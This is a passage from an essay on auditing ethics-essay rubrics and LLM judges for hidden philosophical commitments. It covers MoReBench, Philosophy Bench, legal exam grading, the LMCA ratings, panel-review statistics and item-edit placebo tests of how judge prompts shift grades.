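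This is more care than most rubrics receive. How well the review worked depends partly on who the reviewers were. *MoReBench* reports their education, age, sex and country, but not which moral theories they held.

A rubric item that names no theory can still favor one, as R2 in the doctor rubric does. *MoReBench* prints one of its rubrics in full, for a case in which the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to continue important medical research when a climber, Alex, shows signs of altitude sickness. The absolute weights of the rubric's 20 items total 51 points. Seven items, worth 17 points together, reward naming a possible danger or consequence, such as lost grants, damaged reputations or a heavier burden on the team. The leader's duty of care appears once, among the examples in an item worth 2 points.

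Another item subtracts 3 points if the response claims that one option is "universally the correct option". An absolutist who thinks that a leader may never gamble with a climber's life for research would probably lose those points. A more ordinary Kantian might lose them too, since under the benchmark's own definition of the theory, an agent should act only on principles that she could decide everyone should act on. A particularist would welcome the penalty. The rubric also gives 3 points for a clear conclusion, so it penalizes claims of universality rather than firmness in general, and the schools disagree about whether such claims are a fault. One printed example can't show how common such items are, but it does show that one passed the safeguards.

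Student competitions use similar wording. Judges using the Ethics Cup score sheet (2023) rate whether a team considered the views of people who disagree with it, and whether its answers showed "intellectual humility and a concern for the truth". No school of thought has to reject either criterion. But a judge could mistake an absolute conclusion for a lack of humility, and the second criterion would then work like the penalty in the expedition rubric.

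*MoReBench* compared how highly 14 models ranked each of 16 values, such as truthfulness and care, with how well the models scored, and found no significant correlation. But with only 14 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be significant. The largest was 0.51, for protection, so the test could easily have missed a moderate link.

### Results for five named theories

The companion set of 150 cases instead tests whether a model can reason within a theory it has been given. Each of the five theories has 30 cases and its own rubrics, and the prompt names and defines the theory. *MoReBench* scored 14 models on their final answers and on their reasoning before answering, or a summary of that reasoning where the developer hides the original.

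| Theory | Average for reasoning | Lowest and highest model | Average for final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9 | 44.6–75.4 | 77.4 |
| Benthamite act utilitarianism | 64.8 | 33.3–79.0 | 76.0 |
| Scanlonian contractualism | 62.6 | 41.3–72.0 | 73.1 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 58.0 | 27.9–74.7 | 73.5 |
| Gauthierian contractarianism | 56.7 | 27.3–72.2 | 68.8 |

Contractualism here is T. M. Scanlon's theory, the one in the doctor matrix. Contractarianism is David Gauthier's view that moral rules are those that rational, self-interested people would agree to in a bargain. Models' reasoning scored significantly higher on Kantian deontology and utilitarianism than on virtue ethics and contractarianism. *MoReBench* suggests that the two higher-scoring theories may be more common in academic writing, or that training on human preferences may favour them indirectly.

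The abstract calls this "partiality" towards certain theories, a stronger claim than the results support. Each theory has different rubrics, so a lower average may mean only that the experts wrote harder items for that theory. The gap between utilitarianism and virtue ethics also shrinks from 6.8 points in the reasoning to 2.5 in the final answers. And applying a theory well on request doesn't show a preference for it.

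The responses are the most useful part of this set for an audit. An auditor could grade a Kantian response and a contractarian response to the same case on a theory-neutral rubric, see which items each one failed, and fill in a school matrix with real grades. *MoReBench* does not report such a comparison, and model responses would be a poor substitute for the best essay by an adherent, especially for the theories that models apply badly.

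### Sorting answers by theory

The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Philosophy Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Benedict Brady that gives models 100 everyday dilemmas and measures whether their responses lean towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, or deontology. In one scenario, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score the responses by majority vote.

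Claude models from the 4.5 generation onwards were the most deontological. Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of the requests that would have violated a deontological principle. Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist of the frontier models. Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted the most when given a system prompt to reason as a deontologist or a consequentialist.

These labels describe a model's tendencies, not the quality of its reasoning, so the benchmark can avoid ranking the two theories. But someone still has to decide which theory a response reflects. A model that refuses to hand over the customer data may be respecting a duty of confidentiality, or it may expect the leak to do more harm than the missed deadline. A virtue ethicist might refuse because an honest employee would, and neither label fits her. The problem is harder with the GPT-5 models, which mostly avoid moral language, according to The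 Decoder, so the judges have to infer a theory from an action that several theories could support.

If each of three judges independently mislabelled 20% of responses, their majority vote would be wrong about 10% of the time. But voting can't correct the labels if all three judges draw the line between them in the same wrong place.

The choice of text also matters. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, found that models' reasoning before a decision leaned towards deontology, while their explanations afterwards leaned towards consequentialism. The same model could therefore get either label, depending on which text is classified. An auditor who wants a Kantian essay for her matrix should use one written by a Kantian rather than model answers that another model has labelled deontological.

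### What law examiners do

Law schools have dealt with a similar problem for much longer, because many legal questions have more than one defensible answer. German law gives candidates an explicit right not to have a solution marked wrong if it is defensible and they argue for it consistently and with weighty reasons (Nagl, 2026, *SoK*). Courts fully review whether an examiner has respected this right, but leave most other judgements about quality to the examiner. The right protects the candidate's conclusion but doesn't guarantee a particular mark, so a defensible answer with a weak argument can still score lower than a stronger one.

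Nagl distinguishes two cases when writing disputes into a rubric. If a dispute affects only the result, an item can reward the argument regardless of which result it reaches. If one answer to an early question makes later steps unnecessary, the rubric needs a separate path for candidates who give that answer. Unforeseen solutions should go to the examiner.

The second situation resembles the Kantian's trouble with R2. Once she has argued that the duty to be honest is absolute, she has no reason to weigh harms. Marking R2 as "not applicable" seems fair, but the examiner must still decide whether to mark her out of 24 or 20. She loses four marks out of 24 for omitting a step that her view makes unnecessary, but if the total is 20, she can get full marks for doing less work than her opponents. Nagl raises the same difficulty with a four-point question that decides whether a six-point step is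 needed, and concludes that the examiner must set a rule that gives each path comparable opportunities to score. For essay A, the examiner could award four marks for defending the claim that the duty is absolute.

By contrast, the German legal benchmark *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) uses a model judge to score solutions to 596 exam-style cases on ten dimensions, including whether the result is correct. The judge sees an expert's reference solution. On a subset of 45 solutions, its overall scores correlated fairly well with the average human grade (0.76), but the remaining disagreements were concentrated on presentation and on results reached by a different route from the reference. Nagl, who led both projects, points out that a single reference can thus work against the answers that examination law protects. The benchmark is intended for research and not for grading students,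 so it does not break the rule. A philosophy rubric with a "correct conclusion" item and one model essay would have the same weakness, and the item would be justified for fewer questions.

No study that Nagl reviewed had tested an automatic grader with defensible alternative solutions. The nearest evidence is a Thai bar exam study in the same review. Its three examiners disagreed about how to grade the same answers on points the regulation did not cover. Of 26 model judges, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, which was also defensible. If judges of philosophy essays do the same, they will tend to read a "Depends" cell in the most common way, which will disadvantage small schools of thought the most.

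The legal rule also protects less than a philosopher might want. German candidates may reach different results, but they must all use the same method, which is to state a norm, define its elements, apply them to the facts and conclude. Examiners can mark that method strictly because the profession agrees on it. Philosophers disagree about method too, so an examiner who credited every defensible conclusion could still penalise the particularist under R6.

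## Review by philosophers who disagree

An auditor can only test a rubric with essays that take positions she has thought of. Essays A and B, for example, both assume that a doctor owes the truth about a diagnosis to the patient. A reviewer who knows Confucian medical ethics might reply that in some places the family has traditionally decided what the patient is told. No essay in the test defends that practice, and one that did would earn nothing directly for its main point, because R2 treats relatives as people who may suffer or benefit, not as people with a right to decide.

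When a gap on R2 shows that one side loses marks there, a Kantian reviewer can also explain which demand she objects to and suggest a wording she could accept.

*MoReBench* did not report choosing its second reviewers for holding a different theory from the first. Mahoney's experiment gives some reason to choose them that way, since referees caught a misprint more often when they disliked the results. Reviewers might likewise read a rubric more closely when it could count against their own views.

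### A protocol for adversarial review

The auditor recruits reviewers by philosophical position. Before they see the rubric, she asks each one which answer to the essay question they accept, how firmly they hold it and which theory they would use to defend it. Two reviewers from each school are much better than one, because she can then distinguish a school's objection from a personal one.

Each reviewer first works alone through the items, noting which ones an opponent could reject and which marks the opponent would lose. Reviewers have an interest in removing items that hurt their own side, so the auditor has better reason to take the Kantian's complaint about R2 seriously if a consequentialist independently predicts it.

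Reviewers also propose wording that both sides could accept. For R2, this might be "addresses the harms and benefits to those affected, either by weighing them or by arguing that they do not settle the question". The Kantian could then earn the marks by defending her view.

Adherents then vet the essays written for their side. A useful method is the ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011. Someone argues for a view they reject, and people who hold that view try to tell the argument from one written by a fellow adherent.

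For the doctor question, Kantian readers would get a mixture of essays by committed Kantians and imitations by other people or language models. Suppose a coin toss decides the source of each of 20 essays. A reader who can't tell the difference will guess at least 15 correctly only about 2% of the time, so a score that high suggests that the imitations are missing something.

The reader should say how they recognized each imitation. If a Kantian essay defended honesty by its good effects, it misrepresents the school and needs rewriting. If only the prose style revealed the imitation, the argument may be fine. An essay that passes as authentic can still be dull, so the auditor should also ask adherents whether they would be content to have it graded as their school's best work.

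Next, the reviewers exchange written objections and reply to them. They may change a verdict only if they state a reason, and the auditor keeps both versions so that readers can see whether a reviewer found an error or just gave in to the others. She publishes any remaining disagreements alongside the rubric. A note on R2 might read: "One of four reviewers, a Kantian, holds that this item penalises essays that treat honesty as an absolute duty. The others think such essays should still weigh the harms." A developer who disagrees with the Kantian can keep the item, but readers of the rubric will now know about the commitment.

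### Counting votes on an item

Suppose three consequentialists and one Kantian review the doctor rubric. All four call every item neutral, except that the Kantian objects to R2.

R2 passes by a majority vote of three to one, but that majority reflects only whom the auditor invited. If she had recruited three Kantians and one consequentialist, and everyone had voted with their school, R2 would have failed by the same margin.

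Agreement statistics do no better. On R2, three of the six possible pairs of reviewers agree, and on the other five items all six pairs do. Average agreement over the rubric is therefore

(5 × 1 + 0.5) ÷ 6 = 0.917

which looks excellent. Fleiss' kappa, a common statistic for panels, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Of the 24 votes, 23 are "neutral", so the expected agreement is (23/24)² + (1/24)² = 0.920, and

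kappa = (0.917 − 0.920) ÷ (1 − 0.920) ≈ −0.04

A kappa near zero normally means that reviewers agree no more than chance would predict, so votes that look almost unanimous on the other measure look random here. A reader can't tell from either figure that the only Kantian reviewer objected to the only item that affects Kantians.

Flagging any item with at least one dissent does catch R2, but it also produces false alarms. If each reviewer mistakenly objects to a sound item 10% of the time, a panel of four will flag 34% of sound items, and a panel of twelve will flag 72%. Requiring reviewers to give written reasons removes some of these mistakes. A flag should lead to discussion and, if necessary, a published note, rather than automatic deletion.

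Unanimous approval is weak evidence if the reviewers think alike. Suppose each of four reviewers has a 60% chance of missing a certain commitment. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four miss it is about 13%. But if they share training that makes the commitment hard to see, so that they all miss it together, the chance stays at 60% however many reviewers the auditor adds.

### Whom a convenient panel would miss

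Auditors will be tempted to ask philosophers they already know, and could miss a lot of disagreement as a result. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, 32% of respondents accepted or leaned towards deontology, 31% consequentialism and 37% virtue ethics, and they could choose more than one. On Newcomb's problem, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% taking one.

With figures like these, four philosophers picked at random would include nobody sympathetic to deontology about 21% of the time. Four colleagues from one department or research group could easily do worse. If only one philosopher in 20 holds a view, a random panel needs 45 members to have a 90% chance of including someone who does. An auditor who recruits by position needs to invite only one person, but must know that the view exists.

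The survey is an imperfect guide to which views exist. Its normative ethics question had no separate option for contractualism, so a panel balanced across the three main answers could still leave out contractualists, whose school is in the doctor matrix. It also drew on departments in English-speaking countries and on philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. The reviewer who raised the family's role in medical decisions might not be in that group.

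### One main rater behind a benchmark

Current projects use expert ratings mainly to measure and train models, not to look for philosophical commitments in rubrics. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a prominent example, the LMCA dataset. Each entry contains a text that takes a position, a critique of that text and human ratings of the critique. The topics include ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. The project is based on the assumption that people can often agree on whether an objection to utilitarianism is good even if they disagree about utilitarianism.

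The paper's version of the dataset has 951 rated critiques and six raters. Emery Cooper rated 946 critiques, Caspar Oesterheld 211, and the other four between 25 and 130 each. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, and that Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques. The announcement calls Cooper and Oesterheld conceptual researchers, and Oesterheld has published on decision theory. Both work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Neither publication gives the raters' positions on the disputed questions in the dataset.

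The raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven features. Centrality is how much the position depends on the claims under attack, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. The other five are correctness, clarity, irrelevant material, focus on a single issue and overall quality. The overall score starts from centrality multiplied by strength, which should equal the proportion by which the critique reduces a reader's confidence in the position.

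This rubric has philosophical commitments of its own. When a critique claims that something is intuitive, raters combine their own intuition with a guess about the average person's, which gives intuitions some weight as evidence, as R6 does. Appeals to authority add nothing to a critique's strength, although some philosophers count expert agreement as evidence. If a position text is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. This rule favours whoever wrote the position text, so in a fair comparison of two schools, each would have to be author and critic equally often. The rubric is public, so critics can at least see these choices.

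### How well the raters agreed

To check the ratings, four people rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. They first worked independently, then spent 7 to 8 hours in two meetings discussing their disagreements, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues measured disagreement as a weighted average of the differences in scores, with half the weight on the overall score. Before discussion, individual raters differed from the final group average by 0.08 to 0.13. Afterwards they differed by 0.06 to 0.07, though each person's final ratings are part of that average, which makes the differences somewhat smaller. GPT-5, the best model tested, differed by 0.17.

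Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or differed on how much detail a refutation needs, and discussion resolved most of them. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This supports the idea that opponents can judge arguments by a common standard.

One of the three large disagreements that remained depended on an intuition. According to the position text, poverty does not reduce freedom, because only interference by other people can do that. According to the critique, if one person is born without legs and another has their legs removed at birth by their government, it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that people's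 reactions to such examples are often closely related to the conclusions they already accept, and that different raters might have produced different results.

Keeping old ratings is a practice worth copying. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, which announced an earlier release, says that the dataset stores ratings from before and after discussion, with explanations. A researcher could check from these records whether raters moved towards the better argument or towards the most persistent colleague. Recording each rater's own views as well would show whether critiques of those views got lower marks.

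### From ratings to an index and a judge

The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines three benchmarks. LMCA has 60% of the weight and measures how closely a model's ratings match human ratings. Consistency has 20%, which covers things like not giving "A and B" a higher probability than A alone, and multiple-choice questions in decision theory have the other 20%. The index leaves out a separate set of 130 questions about a model's attitudes in decision theory, so preferring one box or two in Newcomb's problem does not affect a model's score. A philosophy rubric could also separate competence from opinion in this way where its subject allows.

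Perfect agreement with the human ratings would earn 100 on LMCA, but Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible judge would score only about 85 because the ratings are noisy. Even if that judge scored 100 on the other two parts, its index score would be about 91, which is therefore the ceiling. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

Treating the remaining disagreement as noise makes sense when a rater has misread a text, but less sense for the critique about freedom. The paper ranks models against Cooper's ratings, so a model that gave that critique 0.70 would lose marks for agreeing with the other three raters. The effect on the index may be small, since intuitions caused much less disagreement than interpretation did. But the estimate of 85 is based on how well this group agreed, so it can't reflect disagreements with schools outside the group.

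Other projects already rely on these ratings. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) scores models by how closely they match the reference rater on 747 of the critiques. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training Qwen 3.6-27B to predict the expert's overall rating as a single digit. The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five different ways, and the trained judge ranked critiques more accurately than the original model every time. It closed about half of the gap between the original model and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

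Most of the gain came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, the expert had rated 58 model-written critiques at 0.1 or lower. The original model rated 29% of them at 0.9 or higher, while the trained judge rated none of them that high. The improvement held when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the judge had not simply memorised the original wording.

A judge that spots worthless arguments would help an auditor, but success was measured by agreement with the same expert whose ratings it learned from. If those ratings were slightly harsh towards appeals to duty, a judge that copied the harshness would score better, and rewording the critiques would not expose it. There is no evidence that the ratings have this fault. A position-swap test on the model before and after training could detect it, but the project does not report one. The training sets were small, and one of the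 five had 343 critiques, so one person's ratings of a few hundred arguments can noticeably change how a judge grades.

### Philosophers grading with their own rubric

Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, had philosophers write the rubric. They recruited 16 participants in 2023, ranging from undergraduates to professors, and followed them for three years, during which a few dropped out. Each year, a separate group of 11 professors and a language model answered the same philosophical questions. The participants graded the answers without knowing who had written them.

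The rubric scored six items out of 5 each: accuracy, clarity, coherence, argumentative rigour, philosophical depth and originality. The model changed every year, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

| Average grade | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 2.85 | 3.75 | 4.35 |
| Professors | 3.45 | 3.82 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model led on all six items, including originality (3.8 to 3.6). Yet in interviews, participants said AI lacked originality and real understanding. One said that profound work challenges the premises of a question, while AI answers stay within the given framework.

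Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, quotes the version published in 2026, which attributes the mismatch to participants not updating their beliefs as the models improved. He jokingly adds defensive goalpost-moving as another possible explanation. The rubric may also be partly responsible, because none of its six items is specifically about questioning a premise. The participants may therefore have valued something that their own rubric hardly rewarded. Readers can see this possible gap from the interviews, but not from the grades alone.

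The professors' and the model's averages may cover different questions, because each professor answered one question a year while the model answered all of them. The 2025 paper also reports no significance tests. It lists the participants' fields, such as metaphysics or ethics, but not their positions, so readers cannot tell whether Kantians and consequentialists graded the same answers differently.

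The main warning for an audit is that reviewers may not grade the way they think they do. A philosopher who calls R6 harmless may still mark down essays that reject intuitions. The auditor can check for this by having reviewers grade a few matched essays as well as comment on the rubric items.

### A competition with named judges

A larger panel will soon judge complete essays in a competition, run by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, for philosophical essays written mainly by AI. The deadline is 31 October 2026. Entrants may submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic, each with a report on how they produced it. The announcement, *AI Philosophy Competition*, lists 12 judges, including David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Cian Dorr, with more to be announced. The competition offers $6,000 for the top three essays and a further $5,000 for creative methods. The rules, which Weinberg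 (2026) quotes in *A Request from an AI*, allow an AI agent to enter if a human custodian supplies a name and email address.

The organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January, so there is no evidence yet from the competition of how the judges grade. The competition announcement gives no scoring criteria and doesn't explain how the committee will combine its members' opinions. These details would matter to an auditor, because a committee that picks winners by majority can hide a consistent minority objection, as the invented panel did.

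The judges have published widely, so anyone can look up many of their positions. If the organisers released each judge's ranking, researchers could check whether judges preferred essays that agreed with them. This would be weaker evidence than a position-swap test, because the essays would not be matched and entrants can choose their topics. All 12 named judges work in the analytic tradition, so there might be no sympathetic specialist among them for an essay in the style of the later Wittgenstein or Confucian ethics.

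### Cost and limits

Rating a short critique for LMCA took 5 to 15 minutes. Discussion took much more time, about 50 combined minutes for each of the 52 critiques if all six raters attended both meetings in full.

Reviewing a rubric can take less time, because it may have only a few items and people can use it to grade thousands of essays. Eight reviewers who each spent three hours on the doctor rubric would spend 24 hours in total. But *MoReBench* has 23,018 items, and at five minutes per item a single reviewer would need more than 1,900 hours. For a collection that size, the panel could review the general instructions to rubric writers and a random sample of items, with extra attention to those with large weights.

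Small panels are a problem even when carefully recruited. Two Kantians can't represent every Kantian view of lying, and both may have learned in similar seminars what a good philosophy essay looks like. Publishing the rubric with its dissent notes lets philosophers outside the panel add objections with little extra work for the auditor. A panel may also exaggerate the importance of an objection that hardly affects the grades. The Kantian could be right that R2 presupposes a need to weigh harms, even if the judge gives full marks to anyone who explains why the harms are irrelevant.

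## Changing one rubric item at a time

If essays against lying lose marks on R2, the item's wording may not be the cause, even when a Kantian reviewer can explain why it would be. Those essays might discuss the people affected less thoroughly, or the judge might mark them down under any wording. To separate these possibilities, the auditor changes only R2, leaves the rest of the prompt as it was, and has the same judge regrade the same essays. If the position gap shrinks by more than noise would explain, the item was producing part of it.

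Model judges often change their grades when a rubric's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. The auditor measures this part of the noise with placebo edits, which are rewordings meant to preserve an item's meaning.

### Five kinds of edit

| Edit | Example for R2 | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove the item | Everything the item contributes, including its effect on other items' marks |
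| Reversal | "Explains why the answer does not depend on weighing harms and benefits" | Whether the judge follows the item |
| Neutral rewording | "Identifies the considerations that bear on the question and weighs them" | The assumption that harms and benefits are what matter |
| Replacing the named value | "Identifies everyone affected and explains what the doctor owes them" | The choice of value, with the form of the item kept similar |
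| Reweighting | Count R2 half or double | The choice of weight |

Deleting R2 from the prompt is different from leaving its marks out of the total. Suppose essays for lying lead by 1.8 points out of 24, and 1.0 of those points come from R2. Leaving out R2's marks reduces the lead to 0.8 out of 20, or about 1.0 when rescaled to 24. If the judge grades the essays again without R2 in the prompt and the rescaled lead is only 0.7, the other 0.3 may be R2's influence on the marks for other items. Grading for harms and benefits under R2 may lead the judge to look for them in the evidence and the objections too.

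Reversal is only a diagnostic, since nobody would want to grade students with the reversed item. Reversing the item should change the gap more than deleting it does, because essays against lying can now earn marks for what used to lose them marks. If the gap hardly changes, the judge is probably not following R2.

A neutral rewording keeps the part of the item that both sides accept. In this case the rewording may not be fully neutral, because an absolutist about honesty could still object to "weighs".

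Replacing the named value works like a position swap applied to the rubric. Suppose the original R2 gives a rubric share of 1.3 points in favour of lying, and the version about what the doctor owes people gives 0.9 points in the other direction. If each wording helps its own side equally, the effect of the named value is

(1.3 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 1.1

and the rest of the rubric contributes

(1.3 − 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.2

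If the judge never sees the weights, the auditor can change them without collecting new grades. She can test any weighting this way, including those the rubric's author left open. With the item gaps above, doubling R2's weight raises the position gap from 1.8 to 2.4 points out of 24, and halving it lowers the gap to 1.4.

### A worked example

In the invented case, the position gap was 1.8 points under the rubric and 0.5 under a bare prompt, so the rubric share was 1.3. Item edits don't affect the bare prompt, so any change in the position gap changes the rubric share by the same amount. The auditor tries two edits to R2 and one placebo edit to R1, which changes "States a clear thesis" to "Makes the main claim clear". All gaps are out of 24.

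| Version of the rubric | Position gap | Rubric share | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 1.3 | – |
| R2 deleted | 0.7 | 0.2 | −1.1 |
| R2 reworded neutrally | 0.8 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Placebo edit to R1 | 2.2 | 1.7 | +0.4 |

Both edits to R2 changed the gap at least two and a half times as much as the placebo did, so R2 probably accounts for most of the rubric share. The difference of 0.1 between deleting R2 and rewording it is much smaller than the placebo's effect, so the auditor can't tell which works better. Rewording is preferable because it keeps an item that the rubric's author presumably wanted. She also can't tell whether the remaining 0.2 or 0.3 points come from other items or from noise.

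One placebo edit is weak evidence about the noise. If the edit to R2 were just another harmless rewording, it would have an even chance of moving the gap further than a single placebo. With k placebo edits, the chance that it would move the gap further than all of them is 1 in k + 1, so the auditor needs 19 placebos to reach the usual 5% level. With 71 pairs of essays, that means 2,698 extra gradings if each essay is graded once per placebo, which is feasible with a model judge but not with human graders.

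Placebos are needed however many essays the judge grades. Grading more essays gives a more precise estimate of the gap under each wording, but two wordings with the same meaning can still produce different gaps. A confidence interval based on the essays alone leaves out that variation.

Each placebo should resemble the edit it is compared with. Rewordings of R2 are a better comparison for the neutral version than a rewording of R1, which is much shorter. As a placebo for a deletion, the auditor can delete an item that neither side disputes.

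### When two items overlap

Deleting items one at a time can miss a rubric's bias. Suppose the rubric also contains an item R7, "Discusses the likely effects of the answer on patients", and the judge gives one overall grade. The judge may treat R2 and R7 as the same requirement and mark essay A down once for failing it. In that case, deleting either item alone would leave the grade unchanged, because the other item still contains the requirement.

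| Items in the prompt | Rubric share |
|---|---|
| R2 and R7 | 1.3 |
| R7 only | 1.2 |
| R2 only | 1.1 |
| Neither | 0.2 |

Deleting the two items separately reduces the gap by 0.1 and 0.2 points, less than the placebo did. An auditor who tested only single deletions would conclude that neither item mattered, although together they account for 1.1 points of the 1.3-point gap.

Items can also combine in the opposite way. A judge might require data about harms only when the rubric contains both R2, which mentions harms, and R5, which mentions evidence. Deleting either item would then remove most of the gap, so changing one is enough. The two effects, measured separately, would add up to more than the whole gap.

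The remedy is to test items in combination. For a six-item rubric, the auditor needs 22 versions to cover the original, each deletion of one item and each deletion of two. Covering all possible combinations would take 64.

Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, used a crossed design of this kind on whole parts of a judge prompt. They varied how detailed the criteria were, what information the prompt gave about the usual spread of marks, and how the judge had to arrive at a grade. Three options for each gave 27 prompts, which they tested with three models on 153 psychology essays from three British universities. They measured error against human marks, not a position gap.

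Different parts of the prompt mattered most for different models. The level of detail in the criteria accounted for 57% of the variation in error between prompts for Gemini 3 Flash, but had no significant effect for GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. For those two, the method of arriving at a grade accounted for more of the variation, 35% and 32% respectively. These estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval for Gemini's figure of 29% to 78%. Still, item edits, like position-swap tests, need repeating with each judge that will use the rubric.

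Corsi and colleagues found no significant interactions between the parts, but with 27 prompts per model, they had little power to detect any. An auditor faces the same difficulty, because detecting an interaction between two items usually takes more data than detecting the effect of one.

### How far harmless changes move grades

Pol and Xie (2025), in *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs*, ran something close to a pure placebo test. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade ten high-school essays from the Advanced Placement exam in American history. Each model used the official rubric as well as one version with encouraging wording and another that emphasised deficiencies. On a scale from 0 to 6, the average grade was 0.2 points above the human average with the encouraging version and 1.2 points below it with the negative one.

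Ten essays are too few for precise estimates. The negative version also may not be a true placebo, because telling a judge to look for deficiencies may reasonably lead to stricter marking. Pol and Xie checked that the wordings kept their meaning with a program that scores how similar two texts are, and required at least 0.95 out of 1. But the score can stay high even when a change matters in a philosophical audit, since replacing "harms" with "duties" alters only one word. It is safer to have adherents of both schools confirm that a placebo leaves the item's meaning unchanged.

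Stricter marking changes the position gap only if it lowers one side's scores more than the other's. If one side lost 1.3 points and the other 1.1, the gap would change by 0.2 points out of 6. This is equivalent to 0.8 points out of 24, twice the placebo effect in the worked example. Pol and Xie had no essays arguing opposite sides, so we can't tell from their results whether this happens.

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested more mechanical changes on thousands of chatbot answers. They changed the order of the score levels in the prompt, replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with letters or Roman numerals, and added a reference answer labelled with the top score. The table shows how often two of their five judges changed a score on the largest dataset, which has 2,780 answers.

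| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Score levels listed from 5 down to 1 | 24% | 46% |
| Score levels in random order | 23% | 35% |
| Letters as score labels | 18% | 31% |
| Roman numerals as score labels | 17% | 33% |
| Full-mark reference answer added | 46% | 36% |

Most individual changes had small effects. For GPT-4o, changing the order or labels moved scores by an average of 0.16 to 0.34 points out of 5 across the four datasets. Some changes made its scores agree slightly better with human scores. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to keep the scoring repeatable, but they do not report how often scores changed when the prompt stayed the same, so some of these score differences may be run-to-run noise.

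The reference answer gives the judge new information, so it is not a placebo. When Li and colleagues labelled the reference with a score from 1 to 4, several judges tended to give other answers similar scores. An auditor who edits a rubric item should therefore keep any reference answer and its label unchanged.

The order of the items matters as well as the order of the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested six freely downloadable judges by having them grade stories and news summaries on several criteria at once, varying the order of the criteria. Moving a criterion changed its average score by up to 0.80 points out of 5. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 tests.

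Deleting R2 also moves R3 to R6 up one place. To separate the effect of removing R2 from the effect of moving the other items, the auditor can replace R2 with a filler item, such as "Uses complete sentences", and ignore its marks. She can also grade with several item orders before and after the edit and average the results.

Averaging over different orders works much better than repeating the same one. In the experiments on the order of the score levels, three different orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with human graders that ten orders gave, and five gave 87%. Grading ten times with one fixed order gave only 8%. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect.

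### The rewriting of *MoReBench*

The largest published set of edits to ethics rubrics comes from Zhu and Lazar, who argue that *MoReBench* underrates the moral reasoning of language models because many of its human-written items aren't as general as its own rules require. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 items from the 500 public cases and proposed a rewrite for each one that failed, which Gemini 3.1 Pro then accepted or replaced. Together they changed 5,043 items (44%). In a case about refusing medication, one original item rewarded a response for describing the bad precedent set by ignoring a therapist's advice. The new version rewards considering both the importance of that advice and the patient's reasons for hesitating.

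Zhu and Lazar then had one judge, GPT-OSS-120B, score the same model responses with each set of items. The average for 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 out of 100, and every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points. For three strong models, the score on the rewritten items rose from 58.5 to 96.3. Their score on the untouched items barely changed, from 87.0 to 86.8, so a general shift in the judge's scoring can't explain the rise.

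They also compared human-written items with items that models wrote for the same cases. They collected 5,181 pairs from a random sample of 100 cases, each made up of a human item and a model item that GPT-5.4 classified as making the same or nearly the same point. Responses met the human item 81.4% of the time and the model item 89.4%. The difference was 4.0 percentage points for the pairs with the most similar text and 12.1 for those with the least similar text.

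Human items often contained an extra requirement. In a case about keeping a German shepherd in a college dormitory, the human item required the response to assess "honestly" whether the room was "suitable and humane". The model item required it only to consider the dog's welfare and whether the environment was suitable. The same response failed the human item and met the model item.

When models wrote whole rubrics for a sample of 100 cases, three frontier models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the human rubrics' content, and four small models captured 81.2% to 86.2%. To see what each side left out, Zhu and Lazar chose the 100 cases where human items most often lacked a counterpart in the model rubrics. They found 2,542 instances of an item appearing only in the human rubric and 5,748 of an item appearing only in a model's rubric. The table lists the main types.

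| Type of consideration | Only in human rubrics | Only in model rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 (36%) | 878 (15%) |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 (21%) | 2,559 (45%) |
| Epistemic humility | 285 (11%) | 829 (14%) |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 (9%) | 397 (7%) |
| Role obligations or boundaries | 176 (7%) | 173 (3%) |

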